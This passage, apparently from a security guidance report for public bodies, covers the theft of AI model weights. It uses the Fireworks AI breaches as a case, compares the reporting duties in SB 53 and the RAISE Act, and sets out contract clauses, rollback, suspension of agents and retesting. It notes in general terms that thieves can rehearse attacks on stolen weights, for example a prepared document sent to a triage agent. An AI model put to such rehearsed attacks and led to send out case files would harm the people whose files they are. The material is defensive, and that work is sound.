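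Some leaks have been obvious because the files were public. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. But a state that steals a model to prepare attacks has good reason to keep the theft secret.

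A more recent case shows that customers can learn of a breach late. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) reports that Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, found somebody misusing its internal credentials on 6 October. Its first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November, 34 days after the discovery, Fireworks announced that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts. A customer that relied on the first bulletin would have believed for a month that its model was safe.

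An incomplete copy may still be useful to a thief. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the thief can fill in the missing layers from the public version and may get something close to the original.

Fireworks also disclosed a second breach, on 24 October, which began at an outside cloud provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files. Fireworks notified the software company Notion on 2 November but, according to Greig, did not tell it until 6 November that the attackers might have reached customer data.

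Earlier notice is possible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion the same week the company detected it, while the company was still checking whether customers' data was affected. The intruder reached internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with public models.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act uses the same words. If a thief used the triage assistant's weights to obtain case files, nobody would be physically hurt, so the theft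 would not meet this test.

New York's law was originally broader. The version signed in December 2025 required developers to report theft of weights, according to the National Law Review. They had to report a theft only if it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the harm did not have to happen first. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's.

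| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | RAISE Act, as first signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When theft of weights counts | It causes death or injury | It causes death or injury | It shows an increased risk of critical harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from learning of it, or having reason to believe it occurred |
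| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | |

Both laws cover only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common estimate of the number is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³

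which is less than a hundredth of the threshold. Many models that a department could run on its own hardware would therefore fall outside both laws. Companies that only host other developers' models are also outside the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

SB 53 does not require developers to tell customers, including governments, about a theft, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists no such duty in the amended RAISE Act. California may pass a report to the federal government, and New York may pass one to other government bodies, but neither has to. The public can't obtain California's reports through records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the copies that legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 California will also produce anonymised summaries,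 but a department won't be able to learn from them whether its own model was involved.

Laws on personal data may go further and require notification. Uber, another Fireworks customer, filed notices with state attorneys general on 10 November because an intruder had read drivers' licence data. The theft of a model that had memorised personal details might trigger similar duties, so a department that fine-tuned on case files should ask its data-protection lawyers at once whether it must notify anyone.

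### What a contract has to add

Until section 1513 produces reporting rules for defence contractors, a department's right to be told about a theft has to come from its contract. NSA's guidance recommends considering security requirements when drawing up contracts, but it points to incident-reporting terms only for data that comes from third parties. A clause for weights could read:

> The supplier will notify the department within 24 hours of having reason to suspect unauthorised access to any full or partial copy of the model's weights. This includes copies held by subcontractors and, where the supplier knows of it, by other customers. The supplier will give the model version and its checksum. It will list what else the intruder may have reached, including fine-tuning data, system prompts, test reports and credentials, and say which of these it has not yet checked. It will send an update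 every three days until its investigation ends, and will keep all relevant logs for a year.

The 24-hour limit reflects what happened to Uber. Fireworks discovered on 6 October that its credentials were being misused. The next day, the intruder used those credentials, which were still valid, to read Uber's data without triggering Uber's alerts. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connection. A 72-hour deadline would have allowed roughly the same delay.

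The clause covers credentials because they can spread the damage quickly. The coding company Cursor reported on 13 November that a key compromised at Fireworks had let attackers into several internal systems (Le Monde Informatique, *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque*, 2026). Marc David explains that the key opened a store of coding agents' records, some of which contained further credentials. The attack ended with Cursor's marketplace distributing a tampered software extension for about 11 hours. A department should therefore keep a list of every key a supplier holds and everything each key can open, including places where staff or agents may have left other keys.

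If a supplier objects that it can't discuss another customer's breach, it can still give the model version and the date without naming the customer. The department should accept the same duty in return, since a theft from its own servers exposes everyone else who runs that model.

### Disconnecting, rolling back and re-evaluating

Cutting all inbound connections, which NSA's guidance recommends for major incidents, stops an adversary from submitting a prepared document. This gives staff time to work, but the adversary can keep practising and wait for the system to come back. If the intruder may still be inside the network, staff should cut outgoing connections first, because the weights leave through them.

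The guidance also recommends being able to return to the "last known good state" if a system is compromised. This repairs tampering but not theft, because replacing the deployer's file doesn't affect the thief's copy. Rollback can even help the thief. If the department runs version 4 of a model and an intruder copied version 3 from the archive, going back to version 3 would make the stolen copy identical to the running model.

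Staff should still check for tampering, since an intruder who could read the weights may also have been able to change them. They can compare the running model's checksum with the one stored when the department approved that version, and restore the approved file if the two differ. If a suspected stolen copy turns up online, a matching checksum shows which version was taken. A file that doesn't match could still be the department's model, because converting it to another format changes the checksum, so staff would have to compare the weights themselves.

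Stolen weights can't be revoked like a stolen password, because the thief can run the model on their own computer without connecting to a server that could refuse access. When Notion learned of the breach, it disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its data there. This was sensible, but it protected the data only from later intruders.

The exception is when the thief copied only an encrypted file and the key never left its hardware security module, because the thief then has no usable model. The department first has to establish that the intruder did not copy the decrypted weights from a running server's memory. It can then re-encrypt its own copies, including the archive, under a new key and destroy the old one so that nobody can use it to open the stolen file. NSA's advice on deleting cryptographic keys irretrievably fits this situation, although it was not written for it.

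The guidance calls for a full evaluation before redeployment when a deployer changes model versions. A theft doesn't trigger this, because the deployer's model hasn't changed. The earlier results may still be out of date if the testers didn't have the weights, so a deployer should add suspected theft to its own list of reasons to retest.

### What to switch off first

A deployer cannot use these measures to determine which systems are safe to keep running. The department needs a list of every system that uses the stolen model, since several teams may have built on it. It can then use the permission limits described earlier to check them in order, starting with the systems that could do the most damage.

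In the first hour, staff should preserve the logs and replace every credential the intruder might have reached. They should also suspend any agent that both reads outside material and has powerful tools. Suppose the licensing authority runs three systems on the same model:

| System | Reads outside material? | Worst action | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant | Yes | Sends out a case file | Suspend |
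| Appointment assistant | Yes | Cancels an appointment | Staff approve each change |
| Drafting assistant | Only what staff paste in | Misleads its user | Keep running and warn staff |

Suspending the agent may leave staff with a lot of work. If the authority receives 1,000 documents a day and each takes three minutes to sort by hand, it would need about seven people. It could instead switch to the restricted design described earlier, in which the model chooses only a queue and an urgency level.

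Approving 60 appointment changes at two minutes each takes two hours. If the assistant proposes more than staff can check, software should hold the rest until the next day.

A deployer often has to act before it knows whether a theft took place. It can compare the cost of suspending an agent with the extra loss it risks by keeping it running, using the earlier formula but counting attacks per day instead of per year. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the adversary has the weights, an attack comes once every 30 working days, and having the weights raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. For the procurement agent with all its original permissions, whose worst loss was £4,050,000, the result is

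0.3 × (1/30) × 0.3 × £4,050,000 = £12,150 a day

If the agent saves £200 of staff time a day, the department should suspend it on suspicion alone. With the restricted permissions, however, the worst loss is £5,000 and the extra expected loss is £15 a day, so the agent can keep working during the investigation. These figures are invented, but with a gap this large, the decision would be the same even if the estimates were quite inaccurate.

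The next step is to retest the suspended systems with testers who have the weights and anything else the thief may have taken, including logs or old test reports. Meanwhile, the authority can rewrite the system prompt and adjust its filters so that any mock-up the thief has built is out of date. Before returning an agent to service, the authority should remove any permission that could lead to an unacceptable loss if the agent were deceived.

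### Replacing the model

Replacing the model comes last because it is slow and the department needs the test results to judge whether it is worthwhile. It is uncertain how much protection a new or fine-tuned version would add, because attacks prepared on one model sometimes work on another.

Replacing the model is most justified when its output is itself the product, as with a malware scanner, because permission limits don't help there. For an agent, the department may reduce the risk more by spending the same money on narrower tools.

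The department can measure how much replacing the model would help before committing to it. The retest should have produced a collection of attacks that work on the stolen model. Testers can run these against the proposed replacement, then spend the same effort developing new attacks on it, with access to a copy of the stolen model but not the new weights, as the thief would have. If they succeed about as often as before, the department has little security reason to replace the model.
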